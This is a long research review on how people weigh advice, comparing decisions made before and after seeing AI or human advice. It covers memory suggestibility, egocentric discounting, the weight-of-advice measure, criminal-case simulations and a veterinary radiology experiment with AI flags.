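Chan, Meissner and Davis (2018), in *Retrieval potentiates new learning*, reviewed research on testing and found that taking a test reliably improves learning of later material, either by increasing correct recall or by reducing intrusions from other material. They also found that several features of an experiment strongly affect whether testing helps or impairs new learning. Retrieval-enhanced suggestibility may occur partly because testing also helps people learn false material.

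The effect on suggestibility is smaller than the first experiments implied. Butler (2020), in *Retrieval-Enhanced Suggestibility*, pooled 57 comparisons with 4,898 participants and found that acceptance of misinformation increased by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Comparisons from Chan and his collaborators averaged 0.30. Those from other researchers averaged only 0.06, which could be due to chance. The average effect was 0.01 when experimenters gave a warning and 0.23 when they didn't. But only four comparisons included a warning, and the difference was no longer statistically significant once Butler allowed for the research group and whether the work had been published.

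How people encounter the false information also matters. In *Telling a good story*, LaPaglia and Chan (2019) describe their earlier experiments, in which recalling an event first made people more suggestible to misinformation in a narrative but less suggestible to the same misinformation in questions. *The effect of testing can increase or decrease misinformation susceptibility* (2017) reports that whether recall raises or lowers suggestibility can also depend on the delay. A first attempt can therefore make people absorb falsehoods, though it doesn't always, and it can't be relied on to protect them.

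### From remembering an event to making a decision

Unlike an eyewitness, who can't watch the crime again, a radiologist still has the scan in front of her when the AI's advice appears, and can look at the place it has marked. The memory experiments also tested what people could recall later, whereas the radiologist can read the advice on the screen. If a first attempt mainly makes the next piece of information easier to remember, it should do little to make her accept wrong advice on the spot.

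In two experiments, Manley and Chan (2019), in *Does Retrieval Enhance Suggestibility Because It Increases Perceived Credibility*, found that taking a first test did not make people think the recap was more accurate. People who thought it more accurate were also no more likely to recall its false details. These experiments give little reason to fear that recording a first judgement will make someone trust the AI more.

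They are more worrying for training. Suppose a trainee tries to identify a shadow on a scan, fails, and then sees a wrong answer from the AI. If nobody corrects it, the trainee may remember that answer and apply it to the next patient with a similar shadow. The first attempt could make this more likely. A hospital that uses judge-first exercises to teach should therefore make sure trainees eventually see a verified diagnosis.

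### What a first judgement reveals

A first judgement also shows whether the person and the AI reached the same answer independently, which is useful even if the person learns nothing from making it. People who see the advice first may never form a different view, or may form one and drop it without telling anyone.

RisCanvi, a system used in Catalan prisons, estimates the risk that a prisoner will reoffend, and an official then confirms or changes its assessment. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) cites figures showing that officials disagree with RisCanvi only 3.2% of the time, although only 18% of the prisoners it classifies as high-risk reoffend. The officials may have examined nearly every case and agreed, or they may have stopped forming their own opinions. Without a record of what they thought before seeing the assessment,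 we can't tell which.

An example with 100 yes/no cases shows how useful a record of disagreement is. Suppose a radiologist working alone is right in 75 cases and the AI is right in 90, and their errors are independent, so the AI is no more likely to be wrong on a case that the radiologist gets wrong. On average, both are then right in 67.5 cases (75% of 90), only the AI is right in 22.5, only the radiologist is right in 7.5, and both are wrong in 2.5.

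With only two possible answers, the person and the AI agree whenever both are right or both are wrong, which happens in 70 of the 100 cases. Their shared answer is correct in 67.5 of these, or 96%. They disagree in the other 30, and the AI is right in 22.5 of those, or 75%. Comparing a first judgement with the advice therefore separates a large group of fairly safe cases from a smaller group worth checking again. The comparison doesn't show who is right when they disagree, and it doesn't reveal the 2.5 cases where both are wrong.

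To do better than the AI alone, the radiologist has to gain from the 30 disagreements. She starts with 75 correct answers. Even if she never gives up one of them, she must accept more than 15 of the AI's 22.5 corrections, or over two thirds, to finish above 90. Egocentric discounting makes that harder, since it inclines people to keep their own answers.

A real radiologist will sometimes be misled. If she can't tell which of the AI's answers are right and accepts two thirds of them across the 30 disagreements, she gains 15 correct answers and loses five. She finishes with 85 correct, which is better than working alone but worse than always following the AI. She can beat the AI only if she is more likely to accept its answer when it is right than when it is wrong.

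### When the person and the AI make the same mistakes

Errors are seldom fully independent. A faint tumour is hard for anyone to see, and an AI trained on radiologists' reports may repeat their habitual mistakes. Throughout the table, the radiologist is right in 75 cases and the AI in 90, and only the overlap between their errors changes.

| Cases out of 100 | Independent errors | Mostly shared errors | Radiologist makes every error the AI makes |
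|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 67.5 | 72.5 | 75 |
| Only the AI right | 22.5 | 17.5 | 15 |
| Only the radiologist right | 7.5 | 2.5 | 0 |
| Both wrong | 2.5 | 7.5 | 10 |
| Disagreements | 30 | 20 | 15 |
| Share of disagreements in which the AI is right | 75% | 87.5% | 100% |

As more errors are shared, there are fewer disagreements, and the AI is right in a larger share of them. When most errors are shared, a radiologist who never gives up a correct answer has to accept about 86% of the AI's corrections to beat it. Agreement also becomes less reassuring, because only 91% of the answers they agree on are correct, hardly better than the AI's own 90%. If the radiologist makes every error the AI makes, she can't improve on it.

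A hospital therefore needs to know how accurate its radiologists and its AI are on average, and also how often the radiologists are right when the AI is wrong. It can learn the second only by collecting the radiologists' unaided judgements on cases with known diagnoses.

The order of work can lead a person to make the same errors as the AI. A radiologist who would have read a scan correctly may adopt the AI's wrong answer if she sees that answer first.

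### An experiment with simulated criminal cases

Agudo and colleagues measured this influence in two experiments. In the first, 150 people in Spain judged three fictional defendants, accused of homicide, threats and trespassing. For each defendant, they read seven witness statements that all pointed the same way, towards either guilt or innocence, although two were somewhat ambiguous. A fictitious AI rated the probability of guilt as high or low. It was right about the first two defendants and wrong about the last, and the participants did not know how accurate it was.

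Each case had two steps. In one, participants saw the AI's assessment and either confirmed or changed it. In the other, they rated the probability of guilt as high, medium or low without the assessment on the screen. The 76 people in the advice-first group took the steps in that order, and the 74 in the judge-first group took them in the reverse order.

In the case where the advice was wrong, 66.2% of the judge-first group gave a correct judgement of their own, compared with 36.8% of the advice-first group. But in the two cases where the advice was right, 35.1% of the judge-first group judged both correctly, compared with 63.2% of the advice-first group.

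These results compare the judge-first group's answers before seeing the advice with the advice-first group's answers after seeing it. They show that advice strongly affects people's later answers, even when it is no longer on the screen. Because they don't show which order produces better final judgements, they can't establish that judging first helps a lot when the AI is wrong and hurts just as much when it is right.

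The judge-first group lost much of its advantage once it saw the wrong advice, with its accuracy falling from 66.2% to 43.2%. The advice-first group scored 34.2% with the same advice on the screen, and the difference between the groups was not statistically significant. The gap between the groups' last answers was even smaller, at 43.2% against 36.8%, and could easily be due to chance.

Only 10 people in the judge-first group and 15 in the advice-first group adopted the AI's wrong answer. Most of the others who got the case wrong with the advice on the screen, 32 and 35 people respectively, must have chosen "medium", the only other option. The wrong advice mostly led people to choose this compromise, which Agudo and colleagues counted as an error because the witness statements pointed clearly one way.

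The researchers did not report how accurate the judge-first group was after seeing correct advice. Some of those people presumably corrected their mistakes, but we can't tell how many, so the experiment doesn't show whether judging first makes people reject good advice.

The second experiment was larger and more sensitive. 260 Spanish-speaking participants from several countries judged nine cases, three of which came with wrong advice. Agudo and colleagues removed the ambiguous statements and asked participants to give their own judgements of guilt on a scale from 0 to 100.

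Wrong advice again affected people who saw it first, moving their own judgements about ten points in the wrong direction. When the statements pointed to innocence, the advice-first group rated the defendant's guilt at 28.2 on average, compared with 18.1 in the judge-first group. When the statements pointed to guilt, the advice-first group averaged 70.8, compared with 79.8 in the judge-first group. With correct advice, the two groups did not differ significantly.

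Agudo and colleagues take this as a sign that correct advice helps less than one might think and that wrong advice does serious harm. But they had deliberately made the cases easy. People who judged alone were already close to the right end of the scale, so correct advice could improve their answers only a little, while wrong advice could make them much worse. Correct advice could help much more in harder cases, as it seemed to in the first experiment.

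The second experiment confirmed that a better first judgement does not always lead to a better final one. With the wrong advice on the screen, 31.3% of the judge-first group and 29.5% of the advice-first group got all three of those cases right. Similar shares of the two groups accepted the wrong advice at least once (21.1% and 24.2%).

Agudo and colleagues conclude that a person should judge first, the AI should then give a second opinion, and someone else should decide when the two disagree. The first judgement is then made without the AI's influence, and the process does not rely on the person who made it to defend it against wrong advice.

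It would also be expensive, and the third person would have to be accurate. In the example with independent errors, 30 of every 100 scans would go to another radiologist. If she were also right on 75% of them, she would get 22.5 right. Added to the 67.5 that the first radiologist and the AI both got right, that makes 90 correct reports, the same number as the AI alone.

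## How a first judgement changes the weight people give to advice

A hospital could let the first radiologist settle each disagreement with the AI herself, instead of sending it to another radiologist. The accuracy of her final reports would then depend on how much weight she gave the AI's answers relative to her own. Psychologists have measured this weight since the 1990s, mostly with human advisers and questions with numerical answers.

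### Measuring the weight of advice

The standard method is the judge-advisor experiment. A participant (the judge) estimates some quantity, sees an adviser's estimate of the same quantity, and then gives a final estimate. The weight of advice is the share of the distance from the first estimate to the advice that the final estimate covers:

weight of advice = (final − first) / (advice − first)

Suppose someone guesses that a banana contains 100 calories, an adviser says 140, and her final answer is 112. She has moved 12 of the 40 calories between her guess and the advice, so her weight of advice is 0.3. A weight of 0 would mean she kept her first answer, 0.5 that she averaged the two, and 1 that she adopted the advice.

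In *Receiving Other People's Advice*, Yaniv (2004) asked 30 undergraduates to date fifteen historical events. They then saw each question again, with their own answer beside another randomly chosen student's, and could revise their answer. They earned a small bonus for each final answer that was more accurate than average. Their average weight of advice was 0.27, and 28 of the 30 averaged less than 0.5. Yet the advice was, if anything, slightly more accurate than their own first answers, with an average error of about 50 years compared with 56.

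In Yaniv's sample question, a student dates the opening of the Suez Canal to 1905 and sees an adviser's estimate of 1830. The canal opened in 1869, so the student is 36 years too late and the adviser 39 years too early. Averaging the two estimates would bring the student within two years of the right answer. Giving the advice a weight of 0.27 produces 1885, which is still 16 years too late. Errors don't always fall on opposite sides, but when they do, averaging partly cancels them, and someone who barely moves towards the advice loses most of that benefit.

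Giving advice a low weight is a mistake, and counts as egocentric discounting, only if the advice deserves more. *Context of advice*, a thesis chapter, explains that equal weighting is right only if the advice is as reliable as the person's own first estimate. In one experiment the advice came from a random number generator, so any weight above zero was too much. With an expert adviser, even a weight of 0.5 may be too little.

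*Advice Taking in Decision Making* (Yaniv and Kleinberger, 2000) had already reported such discounting in three studies. Participants gave good advice more weight than poor advice, but discounted both. They formed opinions of their advisers quickly, and advisers could lose a good reputation more easily than gain one. This could matter when people judge before seeing an AI's advice. A radiologist who rarely learns the true diagnosis may count each disagreement with her first judgement as the AI's error, and the AI's reputation would then suffer even when it was right.

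Across 129 data sets from judge-advisor experiments, with 17,296 participants, the average weight of advice is 0.39. It rises to 0.48 when the experimenters describe the adviser as good and falls to 0.32 when they describe the adviser as poor. But the weight varies a lot from case to case. In Yaniv's experiment, it was 0.3 or less in 58% of cases, near one half in 20%, and 0.7 or more in 22%. So a person with an average weight of 0.3 may be ignoring most advice and adopting the rest almost entirely, and whether that is sensible depends on which advice she adopts.

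### What discounting costs

The cost of discounting depends mostly on how good the adviser is. A simple model shows this. Suppose that neither the judge nor the adviser tends to guess too high or too low, and that their errors are independent. Let the judge's error variance (her average squared error) be 1 and the adviser's be v. If she gives the advice a weight of w, her final error is (1 − w) times her own error plus w times the adviser's. For independent errors, the variance of that sum is

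(1 − w)² + w²v

and the weight that makes it smallest is 1 / (1 + v). The table compares this best weight with a weight of 0.3 for three advisers.

| Adviser's error variance (the judge's is 1) | Best weight | Final error variance at the best weight | Final error variance at a weight of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (much worse than the judge) | 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| 1 (equally good) | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
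| 0.25 (much better) | 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.51 |

Discounting advice does little harm when the adviser is equally good. A variance of 0.58 instead of 0.50 makes the typical error, which is the square root of the variance, only about 8% larger. Yaniv's data also show a small effect. The best average weight for his students would have been 0.44, but adding the 0.17 needed to reach it to their actual weights on every question would have reduced their errors by only 3% to 6%, a difference that could be due to chance. They had already gained most of the benefit by considering a second opinion at all.

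If the adviser is much better than the judge, giving the advice a weight of 0.3 makes her typical error 60% larger than it need be. Her error variance is twice what it would have been if she had copied the advice (0.51 against 0.25). A doctor who treats an excellent AI as one more colleague's opinion is in this position. If the adviser is poor, a weight of 0.3 is nearly right. Weighting the two estimates equally would then give an error variance of 1.25, which is worse than ignoring the advice.

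Averaging is often recommended as a safe rule for people who can't tell whose estimate is better. Bednarik and Schultze, in *The effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking*, describe earlier theoretical work in which averaging two estimates beat trying to choose the better one in most situations. In the model here, averaging also beats copying the adviser unless the adviser's error variance is less than a third of the judge's. A very good AI could be that accurate.

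Shared errors strengthen the case for following a better adviser. If the errors of the judge and the much better adviser have a correlation of 0.5, the best weight on the advice rises from 0.8 to 1. The judge's own estimate then cannot improve the answer, because the extra error it brings offsets any information it adds.

The formula doesn't apply to yes/no decisions, because a person can't move 30% of the way towards "tumour". *Beyond AI advice* (2026) models these decisions by treating a person's ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice as separate from her general willingness to accept advice. In the earlier example, a radiologist is right in 75 of 100 cases and the AI in 90, with independent errors. A reluctant radiologist might accept the AI's answer in 50% of the disagreements where it is right and 16% of those where it is wrong. A more willing one might accept it in 84%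 and 50%. By the standard measure of signal detection theory, the two are equally good at telling right advice from wrong, but the reluctant one finishes with 85 correct reports and the willing one with 90.

If the radiologist were right in 90 cases and the AI in 75, the results would be reversed, and reluctance to follow the AI would lead to five more correct reports. A first judgement that makes people stubborn could therefore help when they are more accurate than the AI.

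### Holding a view without recording it

People might discount advice because they have recorded an answer, or merely because they have one in mind. The difference matters when choosing whether people should judge before or after seeing advice, because a judge-first rule controls what they record more than what they think. *Exploiting the Wisdom of Others to Make Better Decisions* (Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel, 2012) reports three relevant studies, in which participants estimated the calories in foods with help from other people's estimates.

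In Study 1, 34 students first gave their own estimate for a named food, then saw five other people's estimates and gave a final answer. Another 33 students saw a letter in place of the food's name and had to work out an answer from six other people's estimates alone. These "blindfolded" students had an average error of 66.0 calories, compared with 76.2 for the students who knew the food, although one would expect them to do worse.

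The students who knew the food had started with an average error of 91.2, so the advice helped them. But they left 52.5% of their first answers unchanged. Averaging their own estimate with the five others would have cut their error to about 55. Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel calculated that the average of two randomly chosen estimates would have an error of 74.1, so these students gained about as much from six opinions as they could have from two. Yet they were more confident than the blindfolded students, putting the chance that an answer was within 15% of the truth at 56%, compared with 47%.

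In Study 2, the 45 students who knew the food saw its name together with six other people's estimates and gave only a final answer, without first recording their own estimate. They still did worse than the 44 blindfolded students, with an average error of 76.0 compared with 66.1, which suggests that recording an estimate had not caused the trouble in Study 1. Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel conclude that people who know what the food is form an estimate in their heads, even if nobody asks for it, and then favour advice close to it.

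A radiologist, too, will form some impression of a scan even if the software doesn't ask for one, so removing the box for a first judgement may do little to stop her discounting the AI. In these studies, the closest comparison of the two orders is between the students who knew the food in Study 1, who recorded an answer before seeing advice, and those in Study 2, who did not. Their final errors were 76.2 and 76.0. This suggests that recording an answer first made no difference, but the evidence is weak because the two groups were in separate experiments and those in Study 2 could consult six advisers instead of five.

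In Study 3, with 92 participants, the blindfolded group gave an answer based on five estimates, then learned the name of the food and could revise. Their error was 63.9 before they learned the name and 66.2 afterwards, a difference that could be due to chance. The average error was 78.2 among people who saw the name and the advice together. The blindfolded participants changed about 80% of their answers after learning the name. Their confidence rose from 44% to 60%, but their accuracy did not improve.

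Both groups in Study 3 saw the advice before making their own judgement, and the group that did better had to form an answer from the advice before it knew anything about the case. Software could use the same order with a radiologist by showing her the AI's diagnosis and asking her to accept it provisionally before opening the scan. Few hospitals would want that with a single AI that is sometimes badly wrong. In the calorie studies, one adviser's mistake could do little damage because four or five other advisers diluted it.

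The number of advisers also makes discounting look worse than it would with one. If a judge and five advisers are equally good and their errors are independent, each of the six estimates deserves a sixth of the weight. A judge who keeps her own answer then ignores five sixths of the information she has, compared with half if she had a single adviser of equal ability.

The studies compare having an opinion about the case with having none, so they don't isolate the effect of committing to one. Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel acknowledge that blindfolding may be hard to use outside the laboratory, and that suspending judgement matters less when the decision maker knows more than her advisers.

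### Judging before or after seeing one piece of advice

Rader, Soll and Larrick's *Pushing away from representative advice* (2015) compared people who made a judgement before seeing advice with people who saw the advice first, and the results favour judging first. The Association for Psychological Science's *Some Advice on Advice* describes two of the paper's five studies, in which people guessed the age of a person in a photograph.

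In one experiment, 605 people could earn a bonus for guessing the age of a person in a photograph to within three years. Half saw the photograph and guessed before receiving advice, and could then revise their guess. The other half received the advice before they saw the photograph. The experimenters presented the advice as another participant's answer, but it was the median guess of a separate group, and so probably much more accurate than a single person's guess.

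People who saw this good advice first tended to use it as a starting point and then settle on an age somewhat higher or lower. Rader and colleagues call this the push-away effect, and they found it in all five studies. In one study, lower confidence in the advice statistically accounted for the effect. In another, people who saw the advice first were more likely to judge it unfavourably and to look for further cues.

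People who guess that a face is 38 years old and then read the advice "40" have a reason to think the adviser is sensible. If they read "40" before seeing the face, they have no such check and may look for signs that the face is older or younger. A first judgement can therefore lead people to use good advice more, the opposite of what egocentric discounting would suggest.

Another experiment, with 1,232 people, also included bad advice, such as an age estimate of 20 or 60 for a man of 40. People who saw the bad advice before guessing stayed too close to it, which made them less accurate. Those who had already guessed could see that the advice was far from their own answer, and it influenced them less. Overall, people who judged first were more accurate, though advice improved accuracy in both orders.

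These results don't contradict the calorie studies, because Rader and colleagues let everyone see the photograph and varied only when the advice appeared, while Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel varied whether people knew what they were judging. People also have a lot of practice at guessing ages from faces, so their own guesses are useful. Knowing the name of a food seems to have added little to what people could already learn from five other estimates.

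A hospital's choice is closer to the one that Rader and colleagues studied, since the radiologist will see the scan in either case and gets advice from one AI rather than five colleagues. But the study's advice-first group saw the advice before the photograph, whereas many systems show the advice and the case together. People can also guess an age at a glance, while a radiologist's first reading may take several minutes and leave her with much more to defend.

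### When the advice is far from the first answer

A person who has made a first judgement can compare the advice with it, so the distance between the two affects how much weight she gives the advice. Yaniv tested this with 48 people, again using historical dates. The computer chose advice that was near each person's first answer, at an intermediate distance or far away. The more knowledgeable half gave the advice a weight of 0.33 when it was near, 0.27 when it was intermediate and 0.17 when it was far. The less knowledgeable half showed no such decline, with weights of 0.44, 0.53 and 0.49. The advice reduced their errors by 27%, compared with 6% for the more knowledgeable half.

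In a further experiment with 76 people, Yaniv created the advice by adding years to each person's first answer or subtracting them, so that half of the advice pointed away from the truth. People gave somewhat more weight to advice that pointed towards the truth. When advice was far from their first answer, the more knowledgeable people gave it a weight of 0.27 if it was helpful and 0.18 if it was not. They could evidently tell the difference to some extent, as a radiologist must to beat the AI, but so much of the advice was misleading that their accuracy did not measurably improve.

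Schultze, Rakotoarisoa and Schulz-Hardt (2015), in *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization*, thought that Yaniv's three categories of distance were too coarse to show the full pattern. In six experiments that treated distance as continuous, they found that people gave the least weight to advice that was very near their first answer or very far from it. When the advice was near, people often kept their first answer. As the distance grew, people changed their answers by larger amounts, but once the advice was far away, the change was a shrinking share of the distance.

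A weight of zero can mean that a person ignored the advice, but someone who says 100, reads 103 and stays at 100 may be taking it as confirmation. Schultze and colleagues found that the nearer the advice was to people's own estimates, the more it raised their confidence in their final answers. Soll, Palley and Rader (2022), in *The Bad Thing About Good Advice*, found the same when good advisers largely agreed with a person's own view. The advice hardly changed the estimate or its accuracy, but it significantly raised confidence. People are usually overconfident to begin with, and agreement can make them more so.

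Agreement between two independent judgements justifies some extra confidence, but much less when the radiologist and the AI tend to make the same mistakes. She can't tell from the agreement alone whether they do.

Whether distant advice deserves less weight depends on the kind of errors people and advisers make. If both kinds of error follow a bell curve, the best weight in the model above is the same at every distance. A wide gap shows that somebody is badly wrong, but it doesn't help identify who. In that case, discounting distant advice is another way of favouring one's own answer, and it does the most harm when that answer is the one that is badly wrong.

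But if the adviser is usually accurate and occasionally makes a wild mistake, a wide gap between the advice and the first judgement suggests that the advice may be one of those mistakes and should count for less. The extreme advice in Rader and colleagues' experiment was of this kind, and people who had judged first were right to be wary of it. Another example would be an AI that reads most scans well but fails completely on a badly positioned one. A wide gap can also come from the person's own mistake, as when a tired radiologist overlooks something obvious. If she ignored the AI whenever it was far from her first judgement, she would avoid its worst mistakes but leave her own uncorrected.

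### Why people favour their own answers

Researchers disagree about why people discount advice, and their explanations have different implications for a compulsory first judgement.

Yaniv explains this by saying that people know the reasons for their own answers but can't see the adviser's. On this account, people who know more about a question should find more reasons for their own answer and give advice less weight. In his first experiment, the more knowledgeable students gave advice a weight of 0.20, compared with 0.33 for the less knowledgeable. But he measured knowledge by the accuracy of students' first answers, so the more knowledgeable students also needed advice less, and they could equally have been sensible to give it less weight for that reason.

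On this account, a compulsory first judgement increases discounting only if it makes people think of reasons they would not otherwise have had. It would change little for a radiologist who already studies each scan carefully, but one who used to glance at the scan and accept the AI's mark would now have reasons of her own and give the AI less weight. Cognitive forcing is partly meant to achieve this, so some fall in the weight given to advice is a sign that the step is working. In *What's Accessible Is Expressible*, Reif, Larrick and Soll (2025) also think that deeper engagement makes a person's own view more accessible, and argue that it makes people more likely to tell an adviser what they already believe.

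Even if missing reasons are the problem, having the AI give reasons may not make people more discerning. Rahman, Cowan and Desai recount in *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) that earlier research found adding an explanation can increase reliance on both correct and incorrect AI answers.

Another possibility is that people believe they are better judges than the adviser. Rahman and colleagues cite a study in which people who overestimated their performance relied too little on an accurate AI. Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel accept that some data support this explanation, but object that it doesn't by itself predict that people will give better advice more weight, or rely on advice more when they know less. If the explanation is correct, requiring a first judgement should change little, because people hold this belief before they see the case. Showing radiologists how their record compares with the AI's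 would be a more direct remedy.

People may also stick to an answer to be consistent. If so, the disadvantage should come from recording the first judgement, and it should be greater when others can see the record. Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel doubt that this explains their results. Their participants answered neutral questions alone at a computer and earned money for accuracy, so they had little to lose by changing their minds. The same disadvantage also appeared in Study 2, where participants had no recorded answer to be consistent with.

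In a hospital, the software may store a radiologist's first judgement under her name, where a supervisor could later compare it with the final report. Changing that judgement may then feel like admitting a mistake. The calorie studies show that people can discount advice even without such a record. A record could make them discount it more, so the laboratory results may understate what happens at work.

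Bronfman and colleagues (2015) suggest that making a choice reduces people's sensitivity to the evidence that follows it, an explanation that doesn't involve pride or self-belief. A radiologist who has typed "no tumour" would respond less to the AI's mark, whether it was right or wrong, and perhaps also to anything she noticed on a second look at the scan. This would be a real drawback of committing, and private records and accuracy bonuses would not remove it. Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel mention a related finding by Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt (2003), whose participants made less use of other group members' opinions after choosing one of three options. But reduced sensitivity after a choice can't be the whole explanation, because nobody in Study 2 had to choose anything before seeing the advice.

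Anchoring may also play a part. Judging first keeps the advice from anchoring a person's first answer, but that answer might then anchor her final one. Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel think anchoring explains their results poorly, since two of their studies collected no first answer and theories of anchoring deal with one starting value rather than several. Their objection is weaker when there is a single AI and the person's first judgement is displayed on the screen.

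These explanations all concern people who already have a view, and none accounts for the push-away effect. Rader and colleagues' results suggest that a first judgement also lets people test the adviser. If the advice is close to their own guess, they trust it more than they would have without one, and if it is far away, they trust it less. The net effect of judging first on the weight people give to good advice depends on how often their first answers are good enough to confirm it. A novice whose first answers are mostly poor will seldom get that confirmation, even from an excellent AI.

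### Whether people discount AI advice in the same way

In most of the experiments described so far, participants believed the advice came from other people. According to *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), people trust computers too little in some circumstances ("algorithm aversion") and too much in others ("algorithm appreciation"). They also rely more on systems that they have seen to be accurate or have been told are accurate.

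People were already discounting machine advice in 1995. Yaniv cites a study from that year in which Lim and O'Connor gave people a statistical forecast to combine with their own. The participants gave their own forecast about twice as much weight as the statistical one. This is a weight of advice of about one third, well within the usual range for human advisers.

How people rate an adviser does not reliably predict how they use its advice. Rahman and colleagues describe an experiment in which radiologists rated identical advice less favourably when it carried an AI label, but the label changed neither their accuracy nor their reliance on the advice. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) had participants decide on a donation after talking to an AI chatbot, talking to another person or receiving no advice. Participants rated the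 chatbots as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, but also as more sycophantic. The chatbots gave more facts and more often justified their recommendations. However, donations did not differ between the three conditions. Because neither kind of adviser had a detectable effect, the experiment can't show whose advice people discount more.

In their own experiment, Rahman and colleagues had people make a judgement before seeing the AI's advice. They recruited 240 Americans who had invested in shares and asked them to rank three anonymised pharmaceutical companies as investments. Each participant then discussed the companies with an AI that argued for a ranking the researchers had assigned in advance. After the discussion, participants ranked the companies again. For half of them, the AI tailored its arguments to their circumstances and values but kept the same recommendation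 and evidence.

Overall, 47.1% of participants changed their ranking, 59.2% with tailored arguments and 35.0% without them. The researchers measured the distance between two rankings by adding up how many places each company would have to move, which for three companies gives 0, 2 or 4. Participants who heard tailored arguments started an average of 2.63 places from the AI's ranking and moved 1.48 places towards it, or 56% of the way. Those who heard untailored arguments started 2.67 places away and moved 0.98, or 37%.

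These percentages are ratios of group averages on a coarse scale, so they correspond only roughly to a weight of advice. The 37% is close to the overall average for human advisers. But the rankings had no objectively correct answer, and people give more weight to human advice on such questions, about 0.55 when they know little about the adviser. The experiment also had no human adviser for comparison, and participants exchanged a median of eleven messages with the AI, whereas the older experiments usually showed people a single number. So it gives no clear sign that people discount AI advice more or less than human advice.

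The effect of tailoring is easier to interpret because the researchers assigned tailoring at random. It increased the AI's influence without improving the recommendation, and participants did not rate the AI as more correct or trustworthy. A higher weight of advice is therefore not evidence that people are using advice well.

People can form their own answer first, think the AI is wrong, and still move towards its advice. Participants who began farther from the AI's ranking moved more towards it, even though they judged its advice to be less correct. This fits Schultze and colleagues' finding that absolute movement grows with distance. It doesn't mean that these participants gave the AI more weight, because they also had more room to move. Rahman and colleagues also mention a study in which clinicians moved towards an algorithm's estimates despite strong initial disagreement.

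## What experiments on the order of judgement and advice found

The weight radiologists give an AI matters to a hospital only because it affects how many reports are right. Several research teams have compared the final answers people reach under the two orders, with advice from an AI or a simpler algorithm, and their results conflict. The experiment most like the hospital's choice was in veterinary radiology, with dogs as the patients.

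### Radiologists reading X-rays of dogs

For *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) recruited 19 veterinary radiologists at the pet-healthcare company Mars. Each looked at 40 X-rays and decided whether each of 33 possible findings was present, making 1,320 yes/no decisions in all. They could also note that they would want a colleague's opinion. Every answer was "no" by default.

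The AI, which its developers described in 2021, averaged the predictions of eight neural networks. It gave a confidence for each finding and put a red triangle beside any rated at 60% or more. Eleven radiologists saw the AI's output together with the X-ray (advice-first). The other eight recorded their own answers, pressed a button to reveal the AI's, and could then revise (judge-first). Both groups had a median of nine years' experience.

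Fogliato and colleagues counted a finding as present if at least half of a panel of 10 to 13 expert radiologists had seen it. They deliberately chose many X-rays on which the panel disagreed, so some of the errors in the table are differences of opinion.

| | AI alone | Advice-first | Judge-first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 94% | 91% | 90% |
| Absent findings reported as present | 6% | 8% | 9% |
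| Present findings missed | 18% | 16% | 17% |
| Reported findings that were really present | 52% | 42% | 39% |

None of the differences between the two groups was statistically significant. The accuracy figures can also mislead, because only 7% of the findings were present. Someone who answered "no" to everything would have been 93% accurate, better than either group, while missing every problem. The last three rows are better measures of the quality of the readings.

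The experiment was too small to detect a modest effect. Each group's accuracy has a standard error of about one percentage point, so the true difference could plausibly be anything from a two-point advantage for judging first to a four-point advantage for seeing advice first. Fogliato and colleagues estimated only a 60% chance of detecting a one-point difference even on their main question, how often radiologists agreed with the AI. A one-point difference in accuracy over 1,320 decisions amounts to 13 errors per radiologist.

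The order did affect agreement with the AI. Final answers matched the AI's on 91% of findings in the advice-first group and 89% in the judge-first group, a statistically significant difference. When the AI flagged a finding, 71% of advice-first answers and 65% of judge-first answers reported it.

The red triangle appeared once confidence reached 60%, so comparing findings on either side of that threshold shows this influence. Advice-first radiologists reported 20% of the findings with 55% to 59% confidence and 48% of those with 60% to 65%. Judge-first radiologists reported 25% and 40%. They gave nearly all their answers before any triangle appeared, so their smaller increase must mostly reflect real differences between the findings. The triangle accounts for the extra increase in the advice-first group.

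That effect was weak for findings that needed immediate care, where a mistake would matter most. The two groups reported these flagged findings at nearly the same rate (67% and 65%), but differed more on less urgent ones (76% and 65%). Fogliato and colleagues suggest that radiologists put more of their own effort into the critical findings. They thought of this comparison only after seeing the results, so it needs to be replicated.

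### What the radiologists did with right and wrong advice

The radiologists who judged first changed only 70 of their 10,560 answers after seeing the AI's advice, and they revised only 5% of the findings on which they had disagreed with the AI. In 47 of the 70 changes, they added a finding that the AI had flagged.

The judge-first group would have been more accurate if they had changed more of their answers to match the AI's. Their final answers differed from the AI's on 11% of findings, and the AI was four percentage points more accurate overall, so it was right in roughly two thirds of those disagreements. This is egocentric discounting in a professional setting, though "right" here means agreeing with a majority of experts.

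Fogliato and colleagues also compared the groups separately for right and wrong advice, using only the findings on which they expected experts to disagree least.

| | Advice-first | Judge-first |
|---|---|---|
| **AI right:** accuracy | 96% | 94% |
| Absent findings reported as present | 4% | 6% |
| Present findings missed | 11% | 8% |
| **AI wrong:** accuracy | 62% | 66% |
| Absent findings reported as present | 41% | 36% |
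| Present findings missed | 27% | 25% |

People who saw the advice first were more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. The difference for wrong advice is small compared with its uncertainty (the standard errors are two and four points), so it could be due to chance. One exception to the pattern is that, when the AI was right, the group that judged first missed fewer of the findings that were present.

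The judge-first radiologists were a little less willing to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong, but about as good at telling right advice from wrong. A radiologist who got a finding wrong when the AI was wrong must have agreed with it. From the figures above, the advice-first group therefore agreed with 96% of the right advice and 38% of the wrong advice, and the judge-first group with 94% and 34%. On the signal-detection measure of how well people tell right advice from wrong, this gives 2.06 for the advice-first group and 1.97 for the judge-first group.

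### Time, second opinions and how useful the AI seemed

Fogliato and colleagues found no clear slowdown from the extra step, though they had expected one. The advice-first group spent an average of 189 seconds on an X-ray and the judge-first group 191. Individual radiologists differed so much, from about one minute per X-ray to more than six, that the study could have missed a real difference of a minute either way. The judge-first group also often spent very little time looking at the AI's answers once they appeared, and a first judgement adds almost no time if people then ignore the advice.

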